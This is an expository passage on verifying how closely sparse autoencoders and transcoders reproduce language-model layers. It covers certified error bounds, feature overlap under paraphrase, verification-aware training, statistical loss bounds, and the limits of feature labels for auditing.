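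Such labels can describe the model only if the replacement network computes nearly the same thing. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff published in September 2026, treats this as a verification problem. For a replacement network R and an input h, the difference network is MLP(h) − R(h) for a transcoder and h − R(h) for a sparse autoencoder. The replacement network is δ-equivalent to the original part if every entry of this difference has absolute value at most δ for all h in a region.

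### Bounding the gap in one layer

Ladner and Althoff take a sentence, choose a word with many meanings, and run the model on paraphrases that change only the text before that word. They record the word's vector at each layer, and the region for that layer is a box spanning the smallest and largest recorded value of every coordinate. Because they build each box from these runs instead of propagating a set of possible sentences through the model, the vector from a paraphrase they did not run may fall outside it, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

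Verifying such a wide network is practical because it has only one non-linear layer. The verifier first calculates the exact range of the sum entering each hidden unit. It then encloses each activation between two parallel lines, so that

R(h) = M·h + error, with M = D·S·E.

S contains the slopes of the lines. M is only 768 × 768, so the verifier doesn't have to store an enclosure of all 24,576 internal features, which cuts time and memory by a factor of about 32. Subtracting R(h) from h leaves (I − M)·h minus the error, where I is the identity matrix, so the shared vector partly cancels.

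For a transcoder, the verifier encloses the MLP in the same form and subtracts the two matrices. But the MLP and the transcoder have no matching units, so the verifier cannot use the tighter rule for differences between two copies of a ReLU, and the errors from the two enclosures add up.

To find the smallest provable δ, the search starts at 100 or higher, halves δ after each proof and doubles it after each failure. Once it has one success and one failure, it tries their geometric mean. For example, after proofs at 100 and 50 and a failure at 25, the next value is √(25·50), or about 35.4. A timeout counts as a failure, which can make the final bound looser but not wrong. An attack gives the lower limit by searching the box for a vector with as large a gap as possible.

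For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the certified gap was below 1, which is about as much as the vector varies between paraphrases. The gap was much larger in later layers. The gaps found by attack also grew, so loose verification cannot fully explain the increase. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than sparse autoencoders, as expected, because they have to approximate a computation rather than reproduce a vector.

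Ladner and Althoff found the same growth in the sparse autoencoders of four other models, but with less precise bounds. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median limits were 0.055 and 0.225 when one word changed, and 0.187 and 1.935 when the whole sentence changed. That autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 internal features. For nearly every feature, the verifier could not determine whether it would be among those 32 when the sentence was fully rephrased.

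### Which internal features survive a paraphrase

A small gap does not guarantee that the same internal features stay active. Ladner and Althoff tested this by comparing the 20 strongest features for the original sentence with those at a vector that an attack chose inside the box. Their measure divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and lists with ten entries in common score 10/30, or about 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers for boxes built from three kinds of paraphrase.

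| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Synonyms for all content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
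| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These scores do not measure the effect of the paraphrases themselves. In the paper's main example, a request about culturing a laboratory sample, four of the top eight active internal features have biological labels. Those four disappear when the input is replaced with a vector inside the box that was found by gradient search to suppress them, and no sentence is known to produce that vector. The paper presents their disappearance as the result of replacing a word with a synonym, such as "someone" with "somebody".

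The attack shows only that the overlap can fall this far. To prove that an internal feature stays in the top 20, the verifier calculates the range of each feature's activation over the box, then counts how many other features have an upper limit at or above this feature's lower limit. If fewer than 20 do, the feature is certain to stay. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, this test proved that two or three of the original 20 stay, but could not settle the rest.

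The true number may be higher, because the check does not account for the vector that all the internal features share. The sums entering two hidden units are both linear in that vector, h, so the verifier could calculate the exact range of their difference over the box and rule out some of the apparent competitors.

A change in internal features is also not necessarily a fault in the replacement network. The model itself predicted a different next token for 21 per cent of the mildest paraphrases, and an accurate imitation should reflect such changes. Stable features do not prove that the imitation is accurate, just as a stable attribution map is not necessarily correct, so Ladner and Althoff also bound the gap between the replacement network and the model.

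### Training for a smaller certified gap

Ordinary training fits a replacement network to match the model on recorded vectors. Verification-aware training also penalises the size of the set of possible differences between the two over a whole box. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, this lowered the certified gap by about 90 per cent. The number of active features per token also fell, from 74.4 to 13.9, so the smaller gap did not come from using more features.

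The remaining gap is large, with a median of about 50, even though the box for the median sentence extended no more than 0.69 from the centre in any coordinate. Ladner and Althoff repeated the test with boxes of equal width in every coordinate. The table gives the median certified gap, with adversarial training for comparison.

| Half-width of the box | Original | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
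|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

In the smallest box, both kinds of training almost tripled the bound. With so little variation, the bound probably reflects mainly how well the network reproduces the recorded vector, and the training seems to have made that worse. Verification-aware training outperforms adversarial training only at 0.1 and above, where all the bounds are large.

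### From one layer to the model's output

A circuit certificate limits the error in the model's score, while a replacement certificate limits the error only at one layer. Later layers can amplify that error, as in the proofs based on crosscoders, so a replacement certificate gives a useful influence bound only if the amplification is small.

Ladner and Althoff propose verifying the whole model one block at a time and checking that each block's possible outputs fit inside the next block's box. This does not work yet, because at layer 6 of GPT-2 the boxes are about five times too small.

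A statistical guarantee avoids the need to chain layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the vector at one layer with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then bound the original model's average prediction loss by adding up

- the loss of the model with the reconstruction, using only internal features seen on a separate calibration sample;
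- the average difference in loss that the reconstruction causes;
- a correction for texts that need other internal features;
- a margin for sampling error.

The bound counts as informative if it is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. The bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B meet this criterion, but it is lenient. With 50,000 possible tokens, guessing gives a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. Suppose the model's loss is 5 bits and the reconstruction raises it to 9. The bound is then 9 + 4 = 13 bits plus the last two terms, so it could count as informative even though the reconstruction loses much of the model's predictive ability.

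In Llama-3-8B, later layers were easier to certify, whereas Ladner and Althoff's gaps grew with depth. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the average loss on ordinary text and the second concerns the worst error in any coordinate over a box. An error in a late layer also passes through fewer layers that could amplify it. In GPT-2 Small, depth made much less difference to the statistical bound.

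### Labels and missing internal features

Even a gap of 0 would not show that the labels are right. Suppose an MLP computes f, and two transcoders reproduce its output exactly, one using the formula for f and the other using the formula for g. Their joint units are active under opposite conditions, so their labels would conflict, although both have the same perfect certificate. Ladner and Althoff cite evidence that this kind of ambiguity occurs in practice, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features.

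A small gap also doesn't guarantee that the two computations respond alike to small changes in their input. ReLU(y) and ReLU(y − 0.1) never differ by more than 0.1, but between 0 and 0.1 the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how well the rates of change of six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models agree with those of the original MLPs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In late layers, almost all of the agreement came from transcoder features that closely match the MLP's own neurons. In most layers, the remaining features alone scored only about 0.1. Much of a transcoder's accuracy may therefore come from copies of the neurons it was supposed to make readable.

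A replacement network may also have no unit for a dangerous concept, in which case an auditor who reads its labels will not see that concept, however small the certified gap. Ladner and Althoff suggest that a gap that stays large despite training may be a sign that the network has too few internal features.
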